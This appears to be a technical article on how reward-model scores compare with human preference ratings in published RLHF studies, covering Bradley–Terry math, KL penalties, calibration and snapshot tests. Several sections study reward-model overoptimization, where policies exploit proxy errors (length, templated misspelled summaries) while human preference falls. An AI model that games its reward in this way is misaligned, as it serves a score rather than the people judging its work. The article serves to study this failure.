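# Reward model scores and human preference ratings in published RLHF reports

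## How a reward score can be compared with a human rating

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of its responses. People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to generate responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all built assistants this way.

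In that last stage, the reward model replaces the people whose choices it predicts. Its score normally rises, since the training is meant to raise it. People may or may not prefer the newer responses, and the direct way to find out is to ask them. A few published reports include enough reward scores and human ratings for a reader to compare the two.

Developers use reward models in place of human raters because reinforcement learning needs far more feedback than people can give. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without writing a reward function by hand. Such training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so they showed contractors pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, recorded which clip each contractor preferred, and fitted a reward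 function to the choices. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. Researchers later applied the same idea to language models, using text instead of clips.

### The training pipeline

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a family of models trained to follow written instructions, is a convenient example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the training, which began with supervised fine-tuning. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

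Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. To build the reward model, the researchers took the fine-tuned model, removed its last layer, which produces next-word probabilities, and had the network output a single number for each prompt and response.

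The last stage was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The language model, called the policy at this stage, generates a response, and the reward model scores it. The proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can then collect fresh comparisons of the new policy's responses and repeat the process.

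Anthropic's version of RLHF, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), had no stage of human-written demonstrations. Crowdworkers held conversations with the models and chose between two responses at each turn. Anthropic calls the reward model a "preference model", or PM.

### What a reward score means

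The training loss determines how to read the score. In the simplest form, which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used for OpenAI's summarization models, each comparison consists of a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y_w* and a rejected response *y_l*. The loss on that comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

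where *r* is the reward model's output. If the two responses get equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 the loss is 2.13. Training therefore pushes preferred responses up and rejected ones down, and it punishes confident mistakes most.

The formula comes from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item a positive strength *p* and assumes that a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* with probability *p_i*/(*p_i* + *p_j*). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) follows the usual route from there: write each strength as *e* to the power of a score *r*, and the probability becomes σ(*r_i* − *r_j*). Taking the logarithm of the odds gives

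$$\log\frac{P(i \succ j)}{1-P(i \succ j)} = r_i - r_j .$$

The difference between two responses' reward scores is the predicted log-odds that a human rater prefers the first to the second. Training the reward model minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the human choices under these predictions, which is maximum-likelihood estimation.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged, and a reward of 3 has no meaning without a defined zero point. Developers choose that point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their contractors' demonstrations. Bai and colleagues subtracted the mean score on a held-out set of samples, and they warn that plots in different parts of their paper may use different held-out sets.

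The loss also stays the same if a different constant is added to the rewards for each prompt, because both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt. These constants cancel when comparing the average rewards of two policies that answered the same prompts, so that comparison is safe, but they may not cancel if the prompts differ.

By contrast, a gap of 1 between two scores stands for a particular preference rate as long as the scores keep the scale on which the loss was computed. Some researchers rescale the scores afterwards, and a gap of 1 then no longer stands for any particular rate. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, normalized rewards to a constant standard deviation.

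### Converting between reward, win rate and Elo

Human evaluations usually end in a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's response to another's. With more than two models, researchers often turn the win rates into Elo scores, a rating scale from chess. For a model with rating *E_A* against an opponent with rating *E_B*,

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(E_A-E_B)/400}} .$$

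The formula needs the minus sign because a positive difference means that A has the higher rating, and A should then win more than half the time. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic print their conversion formula without it, which is correct only if the difference is the opponent's rating minus the model's own. Under the more natural reading, the model's rating minus the opponent's, their formula gives a model 100 points ahead a 36% chance of winning. The right figure is 64%, as in the worked example of 1200 against 1100 in *GenAI Arena* (2024), a paper on an open platform for evaluating generative models. The other equations in the Anthropic paper have the correct sign.

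Setting the Elo formula equal to σ(*r_A* − *r_B*) shows that a one-unit difference in reward equals a difference of 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points.

| Reward difference | Elo difference | Odds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 87 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 1 | 174 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 347 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 2.3 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 3 | 521 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

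When a leaderboard updates models' ratings after each match, as chess federations do after each game or event, the order of the matches affects the result. Bai and colleagues avoid this by fitting all the ratings at once, choosing the values that make the observed win counts most likely. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper on a public site where people vote between language models, likewise reports Bradley–Terry coefficients instead of the Elo scores the site once used.

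The table is exact for a single pair of responses. Reports mostly apply it to averages over many prompts, where it is only approximate. Suppose a new policy scores 4 higher than the old one on half the prompts and 2 lower on the other half. Its average lead is 1, which converts to a 73% win rate, but the predicted win rates on the two halves are 98% and 12%, which average 55%. The appendix to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contains a related example with three possible responses whose preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. If the policy must come from a restricted set, the policy with the highest expected reward can differ from the one most likely to win.

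Raters also make mistakes, even when one response is plainly better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps any predicted preference at 95%. Under the plain loss, which leaves out this assumption, a reward gap of 4 implies a 98% preference, higher than such raters would ever show.

### The KL penalty and best-of-n sampling

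A reward model learns from responses that particular models happened to generate. As training changes the policy, its responses drift away from that sample, and the scores become less trustworthy. Researchers measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy π and the model it started from, π₀:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

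To estimate the KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting model, researchers sample responses to many prompts from the trained policy, calculate how many times likelier each response is under that policy than under the starting model, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is measured in nats, and zero means that the two distributions are identical. A policy that generated only the best-scoring tenth of the starting model's responses, in their original proportions, would have a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

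Most RLHF training subtracts a multiple of this quantity from the reward. For one response, Stiennon and colleagues write the full reward as

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

and its average is the mean reward minus β times the KL divergence. They give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those in the reward model's training data. Only the term *r* predicts human preference, so it is the unpenalized reward that belongs beside a human rating.

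The KL penalty varies in strength and can be slight. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.001, which subtracted only 0.1 from the reward of a policy 100 nats from its starting point. They wrote that the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary". In the same runs, reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence.

A policy can also score higher without further training. In best-of-*n* sampling, which Anthropic and Meta call rejection sampling, the developer draws *n* responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculate the resulting KL divergence from the original policy as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives about 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement,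 so they advise against using KL to compare how much the two methods optimize.

### Calibration and overoptimization

A reward model is calibrated if the preference probabilities its scores imply match how often people prefer each response. To check this, researchers take comparisons held out of training, group the pairs by reward difference, and count how often people preferred the higher-scoring response. If the model is calibrated, people should prefer that response in 73% of pairs with a difference of 1. Bai and colleagues found very good calibration for reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and slight under-confidence for those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

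That result covers responses like the ones in the comparison data. Reinforcement learning then searches for responses with unusually high scores, including any that score well by mistake. Gao and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Overoptimization, in their usage, begins when further optimization of the reward model (the proxy) starts to harm the true objective. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the term's strict sense as a regime in which a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward.

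It is easy to confuse this with a milder problem, in which the true reward keeps rising but by less than the proxy promises. Some of that is unavoidable. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent random noise, both with normal distributions. Picking responses with high proxy scores then picks partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, and the expected gain in true reward is the gain in proxy score multiplied by

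$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the true reward and the reward model's error have equal variances, half the apparent gain is real. Under these assumptions, the true reward never falls, however hard one optimizes. When it does fall, Gao and colleagues mainly suspect failures outside the reward model's training distribution. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps.

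A gap between predicted and actual preference is weaker evidence than a decline in actual preference, so a developer who sees only a gap may still want to keep training.

### The snapshot test and its cheaper substitutes

The most direct way to find out which of these is happening is to follow the policy through training, which Bai and colleagues call "a rigorous way to study robustness". Developers save snapshots of the policy at several points, including the start. They have each snapshot respond to prompts from outside the training set, average the reward model's scores, subtract the starting model's average, and convert the result to Elo points or a win rate to get the predicted curve. The measured curve comes from raters who compare the snapshots with each other or with a common baseline, without knowing which snapshot wrote which response. Developers then plot both curves on one graph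 against training progress or KL divergence.

Suppose the average reward rises by 2 between the first snapshot of the policy and the last. This predicts that people will prefer the last snapshot 88% of the time. If they prefer it only 73% of the time, their preferences match a rise of 1 instead of 2. If the score has kept rising but people prefer a snapshot from the middle of training to the last one, the policy is overoptimized in the strict sense.

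In a variant of the test, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different KL penalties, so that some moved much further from the starting model than others. They then asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

The choice of prompts and baseline can change the result of comparing reward scores with human ratings. If the reward model scores one set of prompts and people judge conversations of another kind, part of any gap between scores and ratings comes from the difference in material. If the baseline is a very weak model, every later snapshot beats it nearly every time, so win rates differ by only a few percentage points even when the snapshots differ in quality.

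The larger obstacle is the number of human judgments needed. For a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. Distinguishing 52% from 50% by two standard errors takes 2,500 comparisons, for a difference of only 14 Elo points. Ten snapshots at this precision would need 25,000 comparisons, more than half of the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's base dataset. Good labels also take a lot of work to collect. "Learning to summarize from human feedback" reports that its training set took thousands of labeler hours, plus a lot of researchers' time to keep the quality up.

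Researchers have looked for cheaper alternatives to human ratings, such as a held-out reward model. Bai and colleagues trained one on a separate half of the comparisons and used it only for evaluation.

Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the "gold" reward model and defined its score as the true reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. When they then optimized a policy against a proxy, they could compute the true reward at any point. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. In some runs, they added random errors to the labels to imitate raters' mistakes.

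A gold model makes it practical to plot dense, precise curves, but the results may not hold for people. The main limitation, according to Gao and colleagues, is that labelers sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they want, which a simulation that starts from the labels cannot capture. They add that reward models may be more similar to one another than to people. If so, a proxy and a gold model could make the same errors, and the simulation would understate how far the proxy's scores diverge from human preferences.

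The other common substitute is a language model that acts as the judge. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) tested eight such judges on 55 models for which human votes already existed. The judges mostly put the models in the right order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, but they were much less accurate about the rating gaps between models. When each verdict was recorded only as a win, a tie or a loss, the ratings were off by 27.5 to 63.4 Elo points on average, depending on the judge. An error of 63 points is the difference between an even contest and a 59% win rate. The judges rated strong models too high and weak ones too low.

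A judge that exaggerates the distances between ratings may be tolerable for a leaderboard. A snapshot test measures those distances, so such a judge could make a policy's improvement look closer to the reward model's prediction than people would find it. Kargi and Salinas reduced the average error to 17.9 points by converting the judge's score differences into calibrated probabilities before fitting the ratings. Their method needs no human votes on the model under test, but it still needs votes on other models to set the scale.

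## OpenAI's summarization study: human preference falls while the reward model's prediction rises

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately trained some summarization policies much too hard against a reward model, then asked people to judge the resulting summaries. Later work on overoptimization builds on that experiment but often replaces the human judgments with simulations, as Gao and colleagues did.

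The task was to summarize Reddit posts, which often end with a short summary labeled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The researchers kept 123,169 posts whose TL;DRs were 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and used those TL;DRs as reference summaries. Labelers saw two summaries of a post and chose the one that would better convey the post to someone who could not read it. The researchers measured a policy's quality as the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred its summary to the reference.

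Labelers preferred the finished 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate them. The finished 6.7-billion-parameter model reached about 70%.

### The preference curve

To find out how far they could usefully optimize against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained PPO policies with a range of KL penalties against rm3, an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. They plotted two rates against KL divergence from the supervised starting model: how often rm3 predicted that labelers would prefer a policy's summaries to the references, and how often labelers did prefer them.

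Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries, according to the labelers. With more optimization, measured preference fell further short of the model's prediction. Eventually measured preference declined as predicted preference rose, and the reward model became, in the paper's words, "anti-correlated with human preferences". This is overoptimization in the strict sense, and the reward alone would not have revealed it.

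The paper shows these results in a graph without a table of values, so readers have to estimate the peak by eye. The 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a rough figure. In settings such as summarization, OpenAI's researchers could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective started to fall.

Stiennon and colleagues do list the KL divergence of several policies:

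| Reward model optimized | Policy size | KL coefficient β | KL from supervised model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| rm3 | 1.3 billion | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| rm3 | 1.3 billion | 0.07 | 9.4 |
| rm3 | 1.3 billion | 0.05 | 19.0 |
| Final | 1.3 billion | 0.05 | 18.0 |
| Final | 6.7 billion | 0.05 | 14.0 |

Halving the coefficient multiplied the KL divergence by five. The most extreme policy reached 250 nats, but the table omits it because the paper gives no coefficient for it. Averaged over a 48-token summary, 250 nats makes each token typically about 180 times likelier under the trained policy than under the starting model. For the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, the factor is 1.3. With β at 0.05, the penalty at 250 nats would be 12.5 points of reward, so the researchers must have used a much weaker penalty to get there.

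The training data help explain why rm3 failed. It learned from about 47,000 comparisons, and the most heavily optimized summaries among them came from a best-of-63 policy only 3.2 nats from its own starting model. rm3 later had to score summaries unlike any that labelers had compared. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, adds that the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of reference summaries. Above that level, the reward model had very few human-written summaries to learn from.

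The fall in human preference is much more likely to reflect worse summaries than a change in the labelers' taste. To check for such a change, the researchers included comparisons between the supervised baseline and the reference summaries in most batches, and that preference rate stayed about constant. Labelers also agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on one set of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

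### Summaries from the policy at 250 nats

An appendix contains eight summaries from the overoptimized policy, and their flaws are obvious even to an untrained reader. In one example, a Reddit user complained that a landlord had left a broken fridge unrepaired for a month. The policy's summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It then mentions financial and relational harm, and ends with a profane, misspelled plea for help in changing the landlord's behavior.

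The other seven follow nearly the same template. All eight contain three question marks in a row and the phrase "negatively effecting", and six contain the word "stubbornly". The policy had collapsed onto one kind of output, and preventing this is one purpose of the KL penalty.

Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts. The summary of the fridge post does, but the template also adds details. In another post, a 28-year-old asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. OpenAI's announcement includes a summary from a normally optimized policy, which restates the question in plain English. In the overoptimized summary, the person keeps putting off the hobby for "logistics reasons", which the post never mentions.

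A separate test of the final reward models suggests a possible source of the pleas for help. The researchers took reference summaries from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and are not looking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the unaltered summary higher only 34% of the time, compared with 75% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. About two thirds of the dataset is posts about relationships or relationship advice, where a closing request for help is often appropriate, and the smaller model may have learned to reward such requests everywhere. The paper does not report this test for rm3, so the connection to the overoptimized samples is a guess.

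### Best-of-n sampling and ROUGE

The researchers also tested whether older automatic metrics track human preference better under optimization. ROUGE, long the standard score for summaries, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. For each post, the researchers sampled up to 2,048 summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. They did the same with three reward models, including an earlier one trained on about three quarters of the data, and labelers judged the selected summaries. This method, best-of-*n*, depends only on how a metric ranks the samples, so the different scales of ROUGE and the reward models do not affect the comparison.

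When summaries were selected by ROUGE, human preference peaked at a smaller *n* and a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models, and it seemed to deteriorate much faster after the peak. ROUGE predicted labelers' preferences only weakly. It agreed with them on about 57% of pairs of summaries from the supervised models, where guessing would give 50%, and on about 50% of pairs from the model trained with human feedback.

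The final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model also agreed with labelers less often on these harder pairs, at 62% compared with 70% on pairs from the supervised model of the same size. But labelers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time on the harder pairs. By this measure, the reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have.

The best-of-*n* experiment covers a much shorter distance from the starting model than the PPO curve. Drawing 2,048 samples amounts to only 6.6 nats, and *Measuring Goodhart's law* estimates that reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000. Stiennon and colleagues report, without showing the data, that labelers found best-of-*n* and PPO summaries similar in quality at the same average reward, although the PPO policy had moved further from the starting model. Gao and colleagues later found a broadly similar match between the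 two methods in their simulations, except that reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and then peaked at a higher gold score.

### Length

Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write close to the 48-token limit. The preference also appears in OpenAI's raw comparison data, where the median preferred summary had 32 tokens and the median rejected one had 30 (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*).

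Whether the extra length makes a summary better depends on how much a reader values coverage over brevity. Stiennon and colleagues therefore estimated preference rates at equal length. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts labelers' choices from which policies wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the length ratio, then set that logarithm to zero. This adjustment lowered the preference for the trained models over the references by about 5 points, from 70% to 65% for the larger one. Length accounted for about a third of that model's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

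People did prefer longer summaries, but the reward model overvalued length by the labelers' own standard. The researchers had labelers make small edits to improve existing summaries, then asked other labelers to compare the edited and original versions without knowing which was which. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 76.2% and 66.0%, which narrows the gap from about 14 points to 10.) When an edit made the summary longer, the rates were almost the same, at 88.6% for people and 89.2% for the reward model.

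Optimization can exploit this kind of error, because a policy can earn reward by adding words that people would prefer it left out. The summaries at 250 nats are long, but they are also misspelled, repetitive and partly invented, so length cannot explain the whole drop in human preference.

### How far the result carries over

OpenAI's final policies, at 14 and 18 nats, were far below 250 nats but past the rough limit of 10 in *Measuring Goodhart's law*, and labelers still clearly preferred their summaries to the references. The final reward models were trained on better data, about 65,000 comparisons, some 12,000 of which included summaries from policies trained against rm3, at up to 19 nats. Labelers had therefore already judged many summaries produced by this much optimization. The turning point seems to depend on the reward model and its training data, so 10 nats is not a reliable safety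 limit for other systems.

Still, a policy that beat the references might have done even better with a stronger penalty. The paper does not plot predicted against measured preference for PPO policies trained on the final reward models, so readers cannot tell how large the gap was for the models OpenAI presented as its main result.

Reddit summaries are also a narrow test. The final reward models transferred fairly well to news articles, where the larger one agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). That check used summaries from a supervised model, so it does not show how well the reward model would judge news summaries optimized against it. An open reproduction by Huang and colleagues also found that larger models gain more from RLHF, but GPT-3.5 judged the win rates, so the results do not retest how human preference changes with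 optimization.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a curve of the same shape for models trained on rewards based on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer. In its medical experiment, a separate gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. This gold score also stands in for human judgment, so the experiment supports the general pattern more than it supports the 2020 finding about human preference.

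The curve remains hard to forecast. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use several people's ratings of the same texts, including summaries, to predict how much human-judged quality will rise when a proxy is optimized lightly. Their method estimates both the initial gain and how quickly it starts to level off, and it predicted held-out ratings better than a simpler version that ignored the leveling off. But they tested it only up to 0.10 nats, while the least optimized rm3 policy in OpenAI's list was already at 3.8 nats.

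## InstructGPT: strong win rates, but no published curve of reward against human rating

Stiennon and colleagues kept optimizing a summarization model against one reward model until labelers liked its summaries less, and they plotted the change in preference. In OpenAI's next major RLHF report, published in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to nearly everything customers asked of GPT-3, and labelers clearly preferred the resulting InstructGPT models. But the paper has no graph of human ratings against reward over a training run, and it mentions overoptimization only to explain the KL penalty. Its evidence on how far ratings followed the reward comes from smaller results, mostly in the appendices.

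### The win rates

For the main evaluation, labelers compared responses to prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. The table shows how often labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to other models of the same size. FLAN and T0 are versions of GPT-3 that the researchers fine-tuned on two public collections of language tasks. Each prompt to the few-shot GPT-3 began with a prefix that put the model into an "instruction-following" mode.

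| Opponent | Labelers preferred InstructGPT | Reward lead that would imply this rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% | 1.7 |
| T0 | 79 ± 4% | 1.3 |
| FLAN | 78 ± 4% | 1.3 |
| Supervised model | 73.4 ± 2% | 1.0 |
| Few-shot GPT-3 | 71 ± 4% | 0.9 |

The paper does not report how much higher the reward model scored InstructGPT than GPT-3, so readers cannot tell whether the reward model predicted a win rate of 85% or 99%.

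Labelers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with or without the few-shot prefix. This is probably the paper's best-known result, and it is strong evidence that training on human feedback made the models more useful to the people judging them. It is much weaker evidence about the reward score, because the InstructGPT models were also trained on human-written demonstrations, and GPT-3 was not.

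The comparison with the supervised model comes closest to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, but it is not an exact before-and-after test. The supervised baseline trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, while the policies started from models trained for two passes, with 10% GPT-3 pretraining data mixed in.

A single win rate also doesn't show how human preference changed during training. A policy that climbed steadily to 73% against the supervised model would have the same reported win rate as one that reached 80% and then fell back to 73%. Telling them apart requires human ratings of earlier snapshots. The 95% confidence intervals suggest that each win rate against GPT-3 is based on about 500 comparisons. A coarse curve with ten snapshots would therefore have needed about 5,000 comparisons, a modest number next to the 33,000 prompts whose responses labelers ranked for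 the reward model.

The win rates also suggest how inexact the conversion between reward and preference can be. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73.4% of the time and FLAN to the supervised model 29.8% of the time. If all three models fit on one Elo scale, InstructGPT should beat FLAN 87% of the time, but the measured rate was 78%. The same calculation for T0 gives 88%, against a measured 79%. These are all human judgments, so the reward model did not cause the mismatch. It probably arises because the conversion is only approximate for averages over many prompts. Even a reward model that was right about every pair could therefore appear to overstate a win rate by several points.

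All these figures describe the models in the paper. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), says that the versions on its commercial service were trained on the same human feedback but with a slightly different method.

### Ratings under different KL penalties

One appendix graph comes close to a preference curve. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with different KL coefficients and had labelers grade the responses on a 1–7 Likert scale. Coefficients of 0 and 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 and 0.02. The final models used 0.02, compared with 0.05 for OpenAI's final summarization policies and 0.001 at Anthropic.

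The policy did poorly at a coefficient of 2 because it could barely move from the starting model. Each nat of divergence subtracts 2 units of reward, as much as the policy would gain by raising its win rate from 50% to 88%. In a related set of runs with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, very large coefficients also caused a significant drop in reward on validation prompts. Here both the reward and the human ratings show that the policy improved too little.

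When the KL coefficient is 0, reward model scores and human ratings probably disagree. Without the penalty, nothing limits how far a policy can move to raise its score, so it should end up with at least as much reward as a penalized one. Labelers nevertheless rated its responses poorly. This is consistent with overoptimization and matches what happened to the summarization policies when the penalty was too weak.

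The graph does not quite demonstrate this, however, because it shows neither the average reward nor the KL divergence of each policy. (The caption calls a line marking the result at zero a "reward value", but the axis shows Likert scores.) If it showed both, the experiment would be nearly the same as the one behind the summarization curve, which also varied the penalty. Without them, unstable training remains a possible explanation. In another set of experiments, every run without pretraining text diverged once the learning rate passed a certain level, and a policy that fails in this way may have a low reward as well as low ratings.

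### The pretraining mix: lower reward, similar ratings

InstructGPT's training objective had a further term. After ordinary PPO training, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers call such a loss an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they kept training the policy to predict text from GPT-3's original training data while it also pursued reward. To the KL-penalized reward, they added

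$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi(z)\big],$$

where *z* is a piece of pretraining text and γ, the pretraining coefficient, sets how much that text counts. The paper calls models trained this way "PPO-ptx", and these are the models it normally means by InstructGPT.

Ouyang and colleagues varied γ on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Values of 20 or above restored the performance lost on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, and they chose 27.8 for all model sizes. Raising γ also lowered the reward on validation prompts, as expected when two goals compete, but labelers' Likert scores "appeared to be insensitive" to the exact value of γ.

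So the reward changed while the ratings hardly did. The plotted rewards span roughly one unit. Because the researchers had not rescaled the scores, a one-unit difference corresponds to a 73% preference for the higher-scoring response. If the reward model was right, labelers should have noticed a drop of that size. One reading is that some of the reward the policies lost came from features of the responses that labelers did not care about.

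The other possibility is that the Likert scores were too coarse to register the change. The paper does not include them for these runs, so readers cannot tell how small a difference the scores could have detected. The comparison between finished models slightly supports the first reading. Adding the pretraining term did not greatly change how often labelers preferred the policies to the supervised model, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. But this comparison covers only two values of γ, zero and the final one.

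The pretraining term lowered the reward but barely lowered human ratings, and it restored much of the benchmark performance. This counts against using the reward alone to choose between training methods, though it is not overoptimization. A stronger KL penalty could not replace the pretraining term, because even at a coefficient of 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, the benchmark losses remained and the reward fell sharply.

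### Longer training

The standard run had 256,000 episodes, each with one response to one prompt. The policy responded to each of about 31,000 prompts roughly eight times. The researchers report that training the 1.3-billion-parameter model for longer did not help.

This could be a sign that human ratings had leveled off or begun to fall, but the researchers do not say which measure they used. They doubled the run to 512,000 episodes with three random seeds and tracked two reading-comprehension benchmarks. Scores on both started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. Their graph of these scores includes neither the reward nor the human ratings, so readers cannot tell whether the reward had also stopped rising, which would mean the run had converged, or was still rising with no visible benefit. The researchers leave open whether larger models or more varied prompts would change the result.

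### How the researchers chose their models

The InstructGPT team trusted the reward score enough to use it to choose among supervised models. Loss on held-out demonstrations, the usual guide, began to get worse after one pass through the data, but both the reward score and human preference kept improving with more passes. The team found that the reward score predicted human preference better than the loss did.

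The team also used the reward model to help choose the baselines for InstructGPT. Two researchers competed to find the best few-shot prefix for GPT-3. Each spent an hour with the model and submitted two prefixes, and the winning prefix was the one whose responses had the highest average reward on validation prompts. For FLAN and T0, the team chose the checkpoints with the highest reward.

OpenAI changed methods for the final PPO policies. It trained models at several learning rates and picked the checkpoints with the highest Likert scores from labelers. It also used human evaluations to choose the batch size.

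The paper gives no reason for the switch, but a good one is that PPO training tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The supervised models weren't trained to score well on the reward model, so its mistakes affected their scores more or less at random. The same reward model can therefore be reliable for supervised models but unreliable for policies trained against it.

Choosing checkpoints by human rating also makes the final win rates less informative about overoptimization. If labelers' ratings of some policies had fallen while the reward kept rising, the researchers would have discarded those policies for ones that people liked better, and the published win rates would look just as good. This practice is sensible for a developer who wants the best model, but a high win rate for the selected model cannot rule out a decline in the others.

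The team evidently had much of the data for a fuller comparison. Labelers rated policies trained with different KL coefficients, pretraining coefficients, learning rates and starting models, and calculating each policy's average reward would have required no more human work. Plotting reward against rating across all these runs would have mixed several causes together, but it would have given a first idea of how closely the two agreed. Outsiders cannot easily make this plot because, according to the checklist at the end of the conference version, Ouyang and colleagues did not include the code and data needed to reproduce the main results.

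### How well the reward model predicted labelers' choices

Ouyang and colleagues did test the reward model directly on comparison data. To check whether reward models learn the preferences of particular labelers instead of more widely shared ones, they divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. They repeated this for each group, with three random seeds.

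The reward models correctly predicted 72.4 ± 0.4% of choices by labelers in the training groups and 69.6 ± 0.9% of those by labelers in the held-out group. (An appendix swaps the two figures, but the main text is clear.) The drop of about three points is small, so most of what the models learned carried over to other labelers from the same pool.

Labelers agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler's choice would have. The models could have been close to the best possible accuracy or more than ten points below it, depending on how the disagreements were spread across pairs. If 84% of labelers preferred the same response on every pair, two random labelers would agree about 73% of the time, but a predictor that always chose the more popular response would be right 84% of the time. If labelers were instead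 unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would still agree about 73% of the time, and no predictor could be right more often than that.

The accuracy figures also apply mainly to responses from early in the process, because most of the comparison data came from supervised policies and only some from PPO policies. The paper does not report how often the reward model's preferences matched those of labelers on responses from the finished InstructGPT models, where its errors would matter most. In the summarization study, agreement was lower on outputs from trained policies than on those from supervised ones.

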